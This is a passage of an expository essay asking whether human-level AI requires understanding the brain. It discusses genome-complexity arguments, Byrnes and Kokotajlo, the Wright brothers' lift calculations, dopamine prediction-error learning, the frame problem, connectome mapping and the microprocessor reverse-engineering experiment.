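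This is a good objection to anyone who hopes to work out the brain from the genome, but Kurzweil's 2011 reply proposes studying brains directly and uses the genome only to estimate how complex their design can be. That estimate, however, leaves out what the genome depends on. A bread recipe fits on a card because it doesn't have to include how yeast works. The genome can be short for a similar reason, because it operates inside a living cell, which grows inside a mother and then in a world full of things to learn from. An engineer who wrote the million lines of code would still need a substitute for the cell, the mother and the world.

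How much of the brain's development an engineer would need to reproduce depends on the aim. A baker who has no yeast doesn't need to simulate it, because baking powder produces gas by a much simpler process. There may be simpler substitutes for much of what happens in a developing brain too, though nobody has shown how much.

In a second reply, Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers accepts that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays. But he says that pyramidal neurons, one of its common cell types, differ individually even though they are easy to recognise as a group. He argues that these differences matter and that the genome doesn't specify them, so a brain made of identical pyramidal neurons would not work. He adds that emulating one particular brain, such as Kurzweil's, would be even harder.

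He is surely right about emulating Kurzweil. But the units of a neural network also share one design and become different through training. So the individuality of neurons is a serious obstacle to copying a brain, but perhaps not to matching its abilities.

Even if Kurzweil is right about the 25 million bytes, a short design can be very hard to find. There are 2 to the power of 200 million different files of that length, and almost all of them are useless. A short design may also be hard to understand once found.

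### Could anyone build a mind by accident?

Allen and Greaves argued that understanding was needed because the other routes were too slow. Dietrich and colleagues aimed their remark about lighting a fire at scientists who hope to learn how people think by building a mind. They say this hope gets the flow of information backwards.

They trace the mistake to behaviourism, which was most influential when AI began. This school of psychology held that a full description of what a person does leaves nothing else to explain. Researchers who had also learned to regard the best thinking as logical could then see a program that proved theorems as the beginnings of a general intelligence. When much of the field turned to neural networks in the 1980s, it used simplified neurons based on a 1943 model and left out the cognitive neuroscience of the day.

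The paper discusses one possible counterexample. Some roboticists build robots that develop in stages and learn how to learn, somewhat as children do. But these roboticists base their ideas on what psychologists had already learned about children and animals, so on this account the understanding still came first.

A person can learn that sticks burn and rocks don't by trying to light both. Engineers who train neural networks have plenty of similar knowledge. They know that some designs learn and others don't, often without knowing why. The fire comparison counts against them only if intelligence requires a different kind of knowledge.

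Dietrich and colleagues also write that "emulation is not explanation", and say that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can be very successful without telling us anything of interest about human thought. In 2010 Myers had mentioned protein folding as a problem biologists had yet to solve. AlphaFold made great progress on it by learning from proteins whose shapes were already known, rather than by working through the physics of folding. If a machine can predict how proteins fold without explaining it, the same may be possible for planning or conversation. One could reply that minds are far more complex, but then the dispute is about how far trial and error can go rather than whether understanding is necessary.

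### Complicated mechanisms with simple jobs

Steven Byrnes (2020), in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, shares the pessimists' view of neuroscience but not of AI. He expects that the brain does some useful things in ways that are inscrutable for all practical purposes. But he thinks that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, then write their own code to do it.

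Byrnes has several reasons for expecting inscrutable mechanisms. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit with only 37 logic gates, which performed a task that seemed to need more. Not all of its transistors worked as on-off switches, some of its parts seem to have influenced one another through stray electrical effects, and it ran differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Evolution had far more parts to work with in the brain, and Byrnes suspects that neurons have dozens of minor side effects, some of which evolution used. He also mentions that mathematicians have worked for 150 years on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a simply defined function, without finding out why the pattern they see in it should hold. This supports the earlier point about short designs, and it makes the size of the genome less reassuring than Kurzweil takes it to be.

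Byrnes's best example, taken from Matthew Cobb's book *The Idea of the Brain*, is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons in crabs, lobsters and their relatives. Neuroscientists have mapped every connection between these neurons and studied them for decades with electrodes, cell biology and computer models, but they still cannot fully explain how even small parts of the ganglion work. The same neuron can behave very differently in different animals, and its composition and function can change over time. In 1980 the neuroscientist Allen Selverston asked in an article whether circuits of this kind could be understood at all, and according to Cobb the picture has only become more complicated since. Byrnes warns that he has not checked the research behind Cobb's account.

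The ganglion's output is a rhythm. Byrnes says that he could produce one with a single line of code. It might look like this, where *t* is the time and *T* is how long a cycle lasts:

output = sin(2π*t* / *T*)

The output rises and falls once every *T* seconds for as long as the program runs. If three muscles have to contract in turn, a programmer who knows nothing about lobsters can use the formula three times, with each copy a third of a cycle behind the one before.

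A lobster might do poorly with the formula in place of its ganglion. Some of the unexplained details could be accidents, and others could keep the animal alive in a situation that arises once in five generations. Byrnes makes this point about worms, which leads him to expect that the main principles of human intelligence will be much easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with a hundred neurons. To understand the worm fully, a biologist would have to work out what every quirk is for. But someone building an intelligent machine needs it to do only specific things, such as hold conversations and invent technology, and can ignore everything else.

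He makes the same point with a simple circuit in the eye that detects motion. Scientists have argued for over half a century about two rival models of how it works, one based on a weevil and the other on a rabbit. In 2017 researchers mapped the corresponding circuit in a fruit fly, but even that did not settle the argument. An engineer who wants a motion detector can try both models and keep the one that works better.

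Byrnes is most confident that the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, has a simple job. He regards it as a fairly uniform machine that learns to predict its inputs and to choose actions that bring rewards. He is much less confident that this is true of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, where he thinks evolved instincts are located. An instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in another 499 would survive because it helped on balance, even without a simple purpose.

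Sutton has remarked that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding a person. Byrnes thinks a rat's cortex performs much the same kind of calculation as ours, so an engineer could perhaps reproduce that part of a squirrel's brain without the instincts. But he also says, in a reply to a reader, that the neocortex needs guidance from older parts of the brain, for instance to mark human speech as worth listening to. An engineer could replace some of this guidance by choosing what the machine learns from, since a machine that receives only speech doesn't need an instinct for attending to it. It is an open question whether every instinct that matters can be replaced this easily.

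### Is language like a rhythm?

The ganglion is a convenient example because its rhythm is easy to describe. Someone who knows the length of the cycle and the order in which the muscles contract can write the program without examining any neurons. Byrnes's argument depends on something similar being true of the abilities that make people intelligent.

Some reasoning was understood before it was programmed. Logicians wrote down rules for valid deduction, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a program proving theorems in 1956. But the rules only determine which conclusions follow, and an endless number of useless ones always do. When a chess player's opponent storms out of the room, the player could validly deduce that somebody has left, or that either somebody has left or the moon is made of cheese. Instead, the player wonders what was wrong. Dietrich and colleagues say nobody understands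 what makes one thought relevant and another not, what concepts are, or how people sort things into categories.

Language is also a mixture. One rule gives the past tense of most English verbs, and a list of exceptions covers the rest, such as "went" and "bought". There is no such list for what to say. If a guest remarks that it is cold, the host might shut the window, fetch a jumper or joke about the heating bill. The best response depends on who the guest is and perhaps on what happened earlier that day, and it is hard to see how anything like the sine formula could determine it.

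Byrnes can reply that people know a good conversation when they have one, so the target is still definite. A builder can therefore test a program, but has no description of what to write. The builder of a rhythm generator has both a test and a description. A good test may be enough for someone working by trial and error, who only needs to tell better attempts from worse ones.

He has a better reply, I think it is fair to say on his behalf, in what he writes about the neocortex.

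The learner's job may be simple even if language is not. A machine that predicts its inputs and pursues rewards could pick up the complicated details of conversation from the people around it, without its builder having to describe them. Learning to talk would then be easy to specify, like the ganglion's rhythm. But "predict well and collect rewards" is a goal without a method for reaching it, whereas a description of a rhythm is nearly the program for producing it. Byrnes admits to having only a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that researchers already vaguely understand the neocortex's method. Language models are the obvious test case for whether a machine can learn to talk this way.

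### Which level does each author need?

Marr's three levels, the computation, the algorithm and the physical material, help to show how much understanding each of these authors requires.

| Author | What they want to build, or say others cannot | What people would have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and Greaves | Software as intelligent as people or more so | All three levels, if "every facet of the human brain" is meant literally |
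| Kurzweil | AI that borrows methods from the brain | The brain's algorithms, and enough about neurons to discover them |
| Myers | A brain simulated from its genome | The material, down to single proteins |
| Cannon | A running copy of a scanned brain | None of the levels, given accurate enough measurements of the material |
| Dietrich and colleagues | A machine with human intelligence and psychology | At least the algorithms, and probably the nerves and body too |
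| Byrnes | A machine that does the useful things brains do | What those things are and why they help, plus some algorithm that does them |

Both Myers and Dietrich and colleagues ask for knowledge of the brain's lower levels because they are considering how to copy a brain. Allen and Greaves ask for a science of the whole brain even though the software they want to build would only need to match or surpass people. They argue that designing such software from scratch would take too long. That might be true, but it doesn't show that a designer would need to know anything about neurons.

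Byrnes asks for less, but even his requirement, that people be able to say what a circuit does before they write code to replace it, may be too strong. The builder who trained a network on receipts needed to know only that receipts were the right training data and that a wrong total was a mistake. A person can light a fire with similarly little knowledge of sticks and rocks.

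## What does the invention of the aeroplane show?

Aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping wings, so perhaps a machine could think without working like a brain. The preprint *When Planes Fly Better Than Birds* builds on this comparison, noting that birds inspired engineers but that fixed wings suited their purposes better than flapping ones.

Stated like this, the analogy suggests only that such a machine is possible, which few supporters of the complexity objection deny. Daniel Kokotajlo goes further in a 2021 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, arguing that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI is hard to build.

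### Would the brain look simpler if AI were easy?

People who expect human-level AI to take a long time often list the ways in which brains differ from artificial neural networks. Matthew Cobb, for instance, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Kokotajlo accepts that there are many such differences. But he says human brains would look just as they do now even if transformative AI (Cotra's term) needed only a simple neural network, ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long.

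Kokotajlo's reason is that evolution could not simply make brains bigger and childhoods longer. A brain ten times bigger would need ten times the energy and would have trouble getting through the birth canal. An animal with a childhood ten times as long would be far more likely to be eaten before it grew up. It was better to pack instincts and specialised circuits into a small brain, and since evolution was already working through millions of animals over millions of generations, the elaborate design took no extra resources. He adds that much of the complexity may have little to do with ability, since even a brilliant animal might never reproduce if it were born without instincts.

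The argument is easier to assess in terms of probability:

odds that AI is hard, given a complex brain = prior odds × P(complex brain if AI is hard) / P(complex brain if AI is easy)

Suppose someone starts with even odds that AI is hard, and thinks the brain is 99% likely to be complex if AI is hard and 95% likely if it is easy. Learning that the brain is complex should move them only to odds of about 1.04 to 1 that AI is hard.

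This seems right about complexity in general, but specific facts about the brain could still count as evidence. For example, neuroscientists could show that a particular feature of neurons was essential to reasoning and had no simple substitute. They would be far more likely to find this if AI were hard than if it were easy.

Kokotajlo agrees, and says a good objection of this kind has to argue that AI needs the missing property and that engineers are unlikely to find it soon after their networks are big enough and train for long enough. He imagines a sceptic in 1895 who says that flying machines are far off because nobody can match a bird's energy efficiency or its control in the air. Aeroplanes turned out not to need a bird's efficiency. They did need control, but inventors worked it out within a few years. He takes most seriously the objection that people need very little data to learn,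 though it had not persuaded him in 2021.

The two conditions are fair, but they put the whole burden of proof on the critic. Anyone who predicts that human-level AI is near also needs a reason to think that no missing property meets both conditions.

### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo's essay also examines why the aeroplane was invented when it was. An aeroplane has to lift its own engine, so he guessed that the key variable was the engine's power-to-weight ratio, and that people flew soon after engines matched the ratio of bird muscle. He checked the engine of the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for other engines. Their ratios had risen over time and reached that of bird muscle at about the time of the first powered flights. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment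 determined who invented the aeroplane but did not determine the decade in which it was invented.

Nanjajjar could not find figures for many engines, the weights for most of the steam engines are those of whole locomotives, and the figure for muscle comes from one species of bird. Kokotajlo doubts that these problems change the result much, and he is probably right. A more serious problem is that inventors were also learning about wings in those decades, so one coincidence of dates cannot show that engines were what delayed them.

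Engineers at the time thought that engines had recently stopped being the main obstacle. The speaker who introduced Wilbur Wright's 1901 lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, said that steam engines now weighed only 10 pounds per horsepower and petrol engines 12½ to 15, and that the important problem left was stability. The Wrights flew two years later, which fits Kokotajlo's view that the remaining details take a few years.

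Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a much better engine than the Wright brothers. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly*, it weighed 120 pounds and produced 52 horsepower, against the Wrights' 12. No engine in the world had a better power-to-weight ratio until 1906, according to a museum text on Google Arts & Culture. Langley's aircraft still fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

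Historians disagree about why Langley's Aerodrome crashed. Smithsonian Magazine blames Langley for enlarging his successful small models without allowing for the extra drag. *Langley Aerodrome A*, which reproduces a text from the National Air and Space Museum, adds that the models' structure and controls did not suit a full-sized machine. But according to the Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)*, the aircraft caught on its launcher both times. If that was the only cause, we can learn little from the crashes about how much an inventor needed to know.

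In 1914 a team fitted the machine with an 80-horsepower engine and a different propeller, and it flew up to half a mile, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* from the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, an online museum. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that more power makes the design problem easier, so inventors need fewer insights. But the bigger engine did not solve the problem of steering. The museum says that none of the pilots could turn the machine by more than a few degrees. The Wrights' second powered aircraft had flown four full circuits of a field with only 18 horsepower.

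Kokotajlo made a mistake about the same problem, in an example meant to show how little insight flight would require if engines were a hundred times more powerful. He described a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and its weight slung low to keep it upright. The low weight would not help. A pendulum swings back because it hangs from a fixed point, but the rotors tilt with the craft and push it sideways. Engineers call this mistake the pendulum rocket fallacy. Even with such powerful engines, the design needed an insight Kokotajlo didn't have. In a later review of his essay, he called the mistake embarrassing and said it had made him take somewhat more seriously the idea that AI researchers are missing important insights, though he still stands by the argument.

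### What the Wright brothers knew

LeCun says that the aeroplane came before aerodynamics, but the Wrights did have some theory. They designed their gliders with a standard formula, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* gives as:

*L* = *C*ₗ × *K* × *S* × *V*²

*L* is the lift, *S* the area of the wing and *V* the speed of the air. The lift coefficient *C*ₗ depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The Wrights took their values for it from the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. *K* is a coefficient of air pressure that the engineer John Smeaton worked out for windmills in the eighteenth century.

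The Wright brothers' 1901 glider weighed 100 pounds and should have carried a 150-pound pilot in a wind of 15 miles per hour, but NASA says it could barely lift itself. It produced about a third of the lift the brothers had predicted. The accepted value of *K* was 0.005, but they concluded from their kite and glider tests that it was about 0.0033, which is close to the modern value of 0.00326. At 15 miles per hour, this correction lowers *K* × *V*² from 1.125 to about 0.74 pounds per square foot, a reduction of a third. The glider was missing two thirds of its predicted lift, so the error in *K* explains only part of the shortfall.

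The brothers suspected that Lilienthal's coefficients were wrong. They mounted a small wing and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel and rode around Dayton to make a wind. They could not control the conditions well enough, so they built a wind tunnel, a box with a fan at one end. According to NASA, they made between one and two hundred model wings out of sheet steel, tried them quickly, and chose about 30 for careful tests in which they changed one feature at a time. The Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company's *Kitty Hawk in a Box* reports that Lilienthal's tables proved largely correct. Presumably the Wrights had been applying them to wings too unlike his. By December 1901 they had the most detailed data on wings in the world, and they used it for their 1902 glider and the propellers of their 1903 aeroplane.

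This was more than blind trial and error, but much less than a science of aerodynamics. The formula relates lift to area and speed without explaining why one curved wing lifts better than another, so the Wrights had to measure which wings lifted better. It also treats *K* as a constant, although lift depends on air density, which changes with altitude. NASA points out that the early Wright aircraft never flew high enough for this to matter.

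The Wright brothers measured how steel wings behaved in moving air. Birds also helped them. The blog post *brains planes blimps and algorithms* stresses how long the brothers spent watching birds, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in an essay quoted in *Rodney Brooks on compromising about human-level AI* (2022), says bird flight influenced them in several ways. But they didn't need to know how a bird's muscles or nerves worked. The history therefore supports Rahimi's demand for theory better than Dietrich and colleagues' demand.

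### Fusion, and other ways in which flight was lucky

Fusion power has gone very differently. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how the Sun fuses hydrogen, and they know what a reactor needs: a plasma, or electrically charged gas, that is hot and dense enough and stays together for long enough. Experimental reactors have heated plasma to more than 100 million degrees, several times hotter than the centre of the Sun, but no power station runs on fusion yet. A forecaster who had plotted those temperatures as Kokotajlo plotted engines, and expected fusion power soon after they passed the Sun's, would have been wrong by decades. Reactors need more heat than the Sun because they can't reproduce the gravity that squeezes its hydrogen together.

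Fusion is an awkward example for both sides. It shows that engineers can equal nature on an important variable and still be far from a working machine. But the theory of fusion came before the engineering and did not make it easy, so people who want a theory of the mind cannot assume that a machine would quickly follow from one.

For AI, Kokotajlo proposes network size and length of training as the key variables, with the human brain and a human lifetime as the benchmarks. He acknowledges in a footnote that he has not argued for this choice, though the whole comparison depends on it. Estimates of the brain's computing power also differ so widely that it is hard to say when a network reaches the size benchmark.

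Flight may have been an easier problem. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved once. But this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to reach that level will always find itself alone, even if others would have reached it later. Crows and octopuses have also independently evolved part of the way there.

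Inventors of flying machines also knew when they had succeeded. The Smithsonian and the Wrights' supporters quarrelled for years over how much credit Langley deserved, and the institution's regents did not resolve until 1928 that the Wrights had made the first successful flight in a powered, heavier-than-air machine carrying a man (reprinted in Abbott, 1928, *Relations between Wright Brothers and Smithsonian*). But nobody doubted by then that aeroplanes flew, whereas AI researchers looking at much the same systems have disagreed about whether human-level intelligence has already arrived.

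Even human flight looks incomplete when compared with everything a bird can do. Brooks observes that people still cannot fly up from the ground and perch in a tall tree, and that aeroplanes need large, noisy machinery to take off. "A little more bird would not be all bad," he writes. Airlines have nevertheless done very well with aircraft that cannot perch.

### An aeroplane cannot reach the Moon

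In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020), Brooks used the history of flight to argue for the opposite conclusion. He compared the AI research that began in 1956 to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expected deep learning to change the world, as powered flight did in the twentieth century. But he compared human-level intelligence to the Moon, which engineers won't reach by improving aeroplanes for another hundred years, because the journey takes rockets, which work on different principles.

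In the lift formula the Wrights used, *K* is zero where there is no air, so a wing there produces no lift, however large or fast it is. The brothers treated *K* as a constant, so they could not have learned of this limit from their calculations. Similarly, researchers might see their systems improve every year without learning that their method has a limit.

But Brooks does not say what corresponds to the missing air. By Kokotajlo's standard, he would have to name something that human-level intelligence needs and present methods cannot supply. He says instead that nobody knows how deep "our gravity well" is. On a planet twice as wide as Earth and equally dense, gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably could not reach orbit. Brooks thinks the problem of intelligence could be that hard, or harder. But if nobody knows how deep the well is, it could also be shallow,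 which is hard to reconcile with his confidence that the goal will be out of reach for "a long, long time".

A reader of Brooks objected that there is nothing between Earth and the Moon, but plenty between today's AI and a human mind. The reader preferred a comparison with chemistry. People once believed that the substances in living things could not be made without a vital force, but chemists later made them one after another, each more complex than the last. If AI is like that, useful partial successes may also be steps towards the goal.

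Brooks admits that he held his beliefs first and then found an analogy to fit them. Anyone can do this, since the history of technology includes both projects that succeeded, such as the aeroplane, and projects that have not yet succeeded, such as practical fusion power. An analogy is much better at refuting a general rule. The aeroplane, for example, refutes the claim that nobody can match a natural ability without first understanding the animal that has it. Estimating how long intelligence will take requires knowing how such projects usually turn out. Kokotajlo calls his own case weak evidence and would like somebody to study more inventions with an obvious biological counterpart. Even a good survey would leave open whether intelligence is a typical case, which depends on whether human thought has some necessary ingredient that larger networks and longer training will not provide.

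## How much does cognitive science know about how people think?

If human thought depends on something that larger neural networks lack, cognitive scientists are most likely to know what it is. They study the mind by combining psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy, anthropology and computer science. Their knowledge is very uneven. They can explain in some detail how a monkey learns that a light means fruit juice, but they have no agreed account of how a person works out what a speaker means by a remark about juice.

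### How a monkey learns to expect juice

In the 1980s and 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of single neurons in monkeys while giving the animals drops of juice. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that many people associate with pleasure. At first they fired when the juice arrived. Schultz then began switching on a light shortly before each drop, and after enough repetitions the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the light came on but no juice followed, they went quiet at about the time it was due.

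Their firing matched the difference between the reward the monkey got and the reward it expected. Psychologists already had a formula for learning from such errors, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In its simplest form:

δ = *r* − *V*

new *V* = *V* + α × δ

*V* is the expected reward, *r* is the reward received, δ is the prediction error, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1, the monkey expects nothing at first, and α is 0.5. The first drop produces an error of 1, which raises the expectation to 0.5. The second produces an error of 0.5 and raises it to 0.75, and after many drops the error is close to zero. If Schultz then withholds the juice, the error is about −1, which fits the pause in firing.

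This formula treats each drop as a single event, so it cannot explain why the firing moved to the light. Richard Sutton, who later wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and Andrew Barto had developed a version that updates the expectation from moment to moment:

δ = *r* + γ × *V*(next moment) − *V*(this moment)

The number γ is slightly below 1, because a delayed reward is worth a little less. When the light comes on, the expected reward jumps from zero to nearly 1 before any juice arrives, so the error is nearly 1. The monkey cannot predict when the light will come on, so this error never fades. When the juice arrives, it is no better than the monkey expected, so the error is zero. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this method accounted for the recordings.

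The theory covers all three of Marr's levels, which is rare. It describes what the brain computes and why (a prediction of reward, which helps an animal choose), an algorithm for computing it, and the neurons that carry the signal. It also poses a problem for the view of Dietrich and colleagues that people cannot learn how minds work by building machines. Sutton started from psychologists' work on animal learning, and neuroscientists then used his algorithm to make sense of a brain.

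Dopamine neurons also respond to other things, such as movement, and in 2022 Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory proposed a rival theory in which dopamine helps an animal to work backwards from a reward to its cause. Even if the standard theory is right, it assumes that the monkey can recognise the light as the same light each time and connect the juice with the light rather than with the experimenter's cough. Both tasks are fairly easy in a bare laboratory but much harder in ordinary life.

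### What is a concept?

Recognising something as another light, or another dog, requires a concept, and psychologists have several incompatible theories of what concepts are. The oldest theory is that a concept is a definition, such as "unmarried man" for "bachelor". But the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that nobody can find a feature that all games share, although people use the word "game" without difficulty.

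In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and agree more quickly that a robin is a bird. This suggested that people compare each animal with a typical bird rather than with a definition. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people also rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447. The participants presumably knew that both numbers are equally odd, so people may give such ratings even when they do have a definition.

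Typical examples are also hard to combine. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but it is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

Other psychologists think people remember many individual examples and compare new things with all of them. These models are good at predicting how people will sort unfamiliar shapes. They do less well at explaining an experiment in which Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look and smell like a skunk. Older children said it was still a raccoon, apparently because they had some idea of what makes an animal the kind of animal it is.

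People may well use all of these methods, but cognitive scientists would then have to explain how people choose between them. Engineers have not had to settle which methods people use. They can, for example, build a network that labels photographs of birds without deciding whether the concept of a bird is a definition, a typical example or a collection of memories.

### The hill on the map

Cognitive scientists understand just as little about how people choose what to pay attention to. The cognitive scientist Nicholas Cassimatis, in *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem* (2006), gives the example of a map with a symbol for a hill. A walker who sees the symbol will expect a hill, unless the mapmaker was lying, a developer has flattened the hill, or the map shows shifting sand dunes. But if people carefully preserve the dunes as part of a historical site, the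 walker should expect a hill after all. Nobody could have taught the walker all these exceptions in advance, yet people recognise them almost instantly.

Suppose a programmer wants a robot to do the same. She gives it the rule that a hill symbol means a hill, and adds an exception for dunes. The robot has also stored the map's price, the colour of its cover and thousands of other facts, and checking whether each one affects the hill would take far too long. So she adds a rule of thumb that on sandy ground the robot should check the map's date. But the robot will need thousands of rules of thumb, and a way to tell that this one applies now rather than the one about drying a wet map. A further rule for choosing among them would raise the same problem.

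The philosopher Michael Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, sets out this regress, which he takes from the philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus. The robot also cannot fetch a fact and then decide whether it is relevant, because it would have to fetch everything it knows. Wheeler uses the term "frame problem" for the difficulty of explaining how people or machines avoid this. The name comes from a narrower puzzle in logic-based AI research about how to describe what an action leaves unchanged. The philosopher Jerry Fodor described the general version as an engineer's view of "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

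People don't consider everything, and they settle for decisions that are good enough. But as Wheeler points out, leaving things out helps only if they are mostly irrelevant. A walker who ignored facts at random would ignore the sand as often as the colour of the cover, so an account of how people think has to explain how they ignore mostly what is irrelevant.

Wheeler draws his own suggestion from robotics. Within a familiar situation, a robot may need only special-purpose links between what it senses and what it does, without searching through stored facts. He thinks adapting to an endless variety of new situations takes more, perhaps a system whose parts continuously influence one another. Dreyfus disagreed with parts of this, and neither has persuaded the whole field.

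The regress is a problem for a system that searches through a list of rules. A trained neural network doesn't do that, so it may never face the regress. Wheeler thought in 2008 that networks had mostly avoided the problem by working in small, closed worlds, and he could still ask how a network would cope in a situation unlike any in its training. But a network might cope very well while psychologists still had no idea how people do it. Wheeler says the usual test of a proposed solution is whether someone can build a working robot. The frame problem is therefore better evidence of a gap in psychology than of a barrier to engineering.

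### Mapping brains

Another way to learn how people think is to study the brain's physical structure. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace every fibre from slice to slice. They first mapped a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, and have since mapped a piece of a mammal's brain.

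| Nervous system | Year of map | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, whole animal | 1986 | 302 | About 7,000 |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | About 139,000 | About 50 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, one cubic millimetre | 2025 | Over 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons | About 500 million |
| Human brain | None | About 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

A human brain has at least 200,000 times, and perhaps two million times, as many synapses as the piece of mouse cortex. The largest maps grew about 70,000-fold between 1986 and 2025. At that average rate, they would reach the size of a human brain in about 45 to 50 years. Three maps are weak evidence of a trend, though, and the estimate covers only drawing the map.

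A map of the connections also leaves out much of what determines how a brain behaves. The blog post *From Connectomics to AGI* lists things such maps usually omit, including support cells called glia, direct electrical connections between neurons, and chemicals such as dopamine, which can change how a circuit behaves without changing its wiring. Even genetically identical worms have different connections. Researchers had already fully mapped the thirty or so neurons in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, and the map left a great deal unexplained.

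Simulations based on connectomes have done better than this might suggest. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fruit fly's whole brain using the same simple rule for every neuron. A neuron's voltage leaks away between incoming spikes, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. They used the model to predict which other neurons would have this effect, and confirmed predictions by activating the neurons in living flies. But the model does not include hunger, and a real fly's interest in sugar depends a good deal on how recently it has eaten.

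Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took a different approach to the fly's visual system in the same year. They knew how its neurons were connected but not how strong the connections were or how each kind of neuron behaved. So they built a neural network with the same wiring and trained it to detect motion in videos, which gave them estimates of these unknown properties. The activity of its simulated neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Wiring alone had not settled the long argument over how insects detect motion. The researchers got much further by also assuming what the circuit was for, an assumption that belongs to the most abstract of Marr's levels.

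Both results concern small parts of what a fly does. No simulation yet reproduces everything that even the worm can do, although its wiring was mapped forty years ago. The OpenWorm project has connected the worm's wiring to a simulated body in simulated fluid, but researchers still have to estimate many properties of the neurons. Emulating a person, which means running a copy of a brain that thinks as the original did, would require measuring these properties for every neuron, along with the chemistry that wiring maps leave out.

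### Neuroscientists and Donkey Kong

Better maps and recordings might still not lead to understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand completely. The chip has 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and ran the Apple I computer, while a close relative ran Atari's early game consoles. Another team had photographed the chip and traced its wiring well enough to simulate every transistor, so Jonas and Kording could record from all of them at once while the processor started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

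An engineering student learns that a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then perhaps adds the numbers in two small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would produce that kind of description.

An algorithm designed to find types of neuron first sorted the chip's transistors into several types according to their connections. Some of these groups corresponded to functions on the chip, but the transistors are physically all of one type.

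Next they disabled transistors one at a time, much as neurologists study patients with brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The other 385 affected only one or two of the games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that one game happened to need and another did not, but a careless researcher might conclude that some were Donkey Kong transistors.

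They also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a particular sight. They found five clear examples, none of which directly controlled brightness. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms similar to those in brains, but the rhythms were a by-product of the computation and revealed little about it.

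Some methods did better. One, which tests whether activity in one region helps predict later activity in another, correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the processor keeps its results. But it missed that the accumulator also affects the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, which included the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Only someone who already understood processors could tell that these signals were important.

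Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from a chip to a brain. Many of the differences made the chip easier to study. It has one kind of transistor and no randomness, while a brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. But they only watched the games start up, and tasks that isolated a single operation might have revealed more. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether a brain is organised into levels of modules as a processor is. If it isn't, even a method that worked on the chip might fail on a brain.

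The essay *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers that somebody has hit with a hammer. She finds that all the ones with no picture have damaged video cards, and correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to display a picture. The essay criticizes neuroscientists for accumulating effects like this one without a standard theory to explain them.

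Researchers could explain Schultz's dopamine recordings once they had such a theory, in this case an algorithm to compare the recordings with. Jonas and Kording agree that the right structure would be reasonably easy to test if someone could think of it. So their experiment is a good reason to doubt that more data will be enough, but not to think that brains can't be understood.

It also shows that copying a machine can be easier than understanding it. The map of the chip and the known behaviour of a transistor were enough to run Donkey Kong, but none of the methods explained how the chip ran the game. Cannon expected an accurate brain scan to allow the same kind of copying without understanding, though nobody has the same information about a brain.

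### A machine that predicts what people will choose

Most theories in psychology cover a single ability. A theory of how people gamble, for example, doesn't explain how they remember lists of words. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover many abilities with one system, Centaur, relying almost entirely on engineering.

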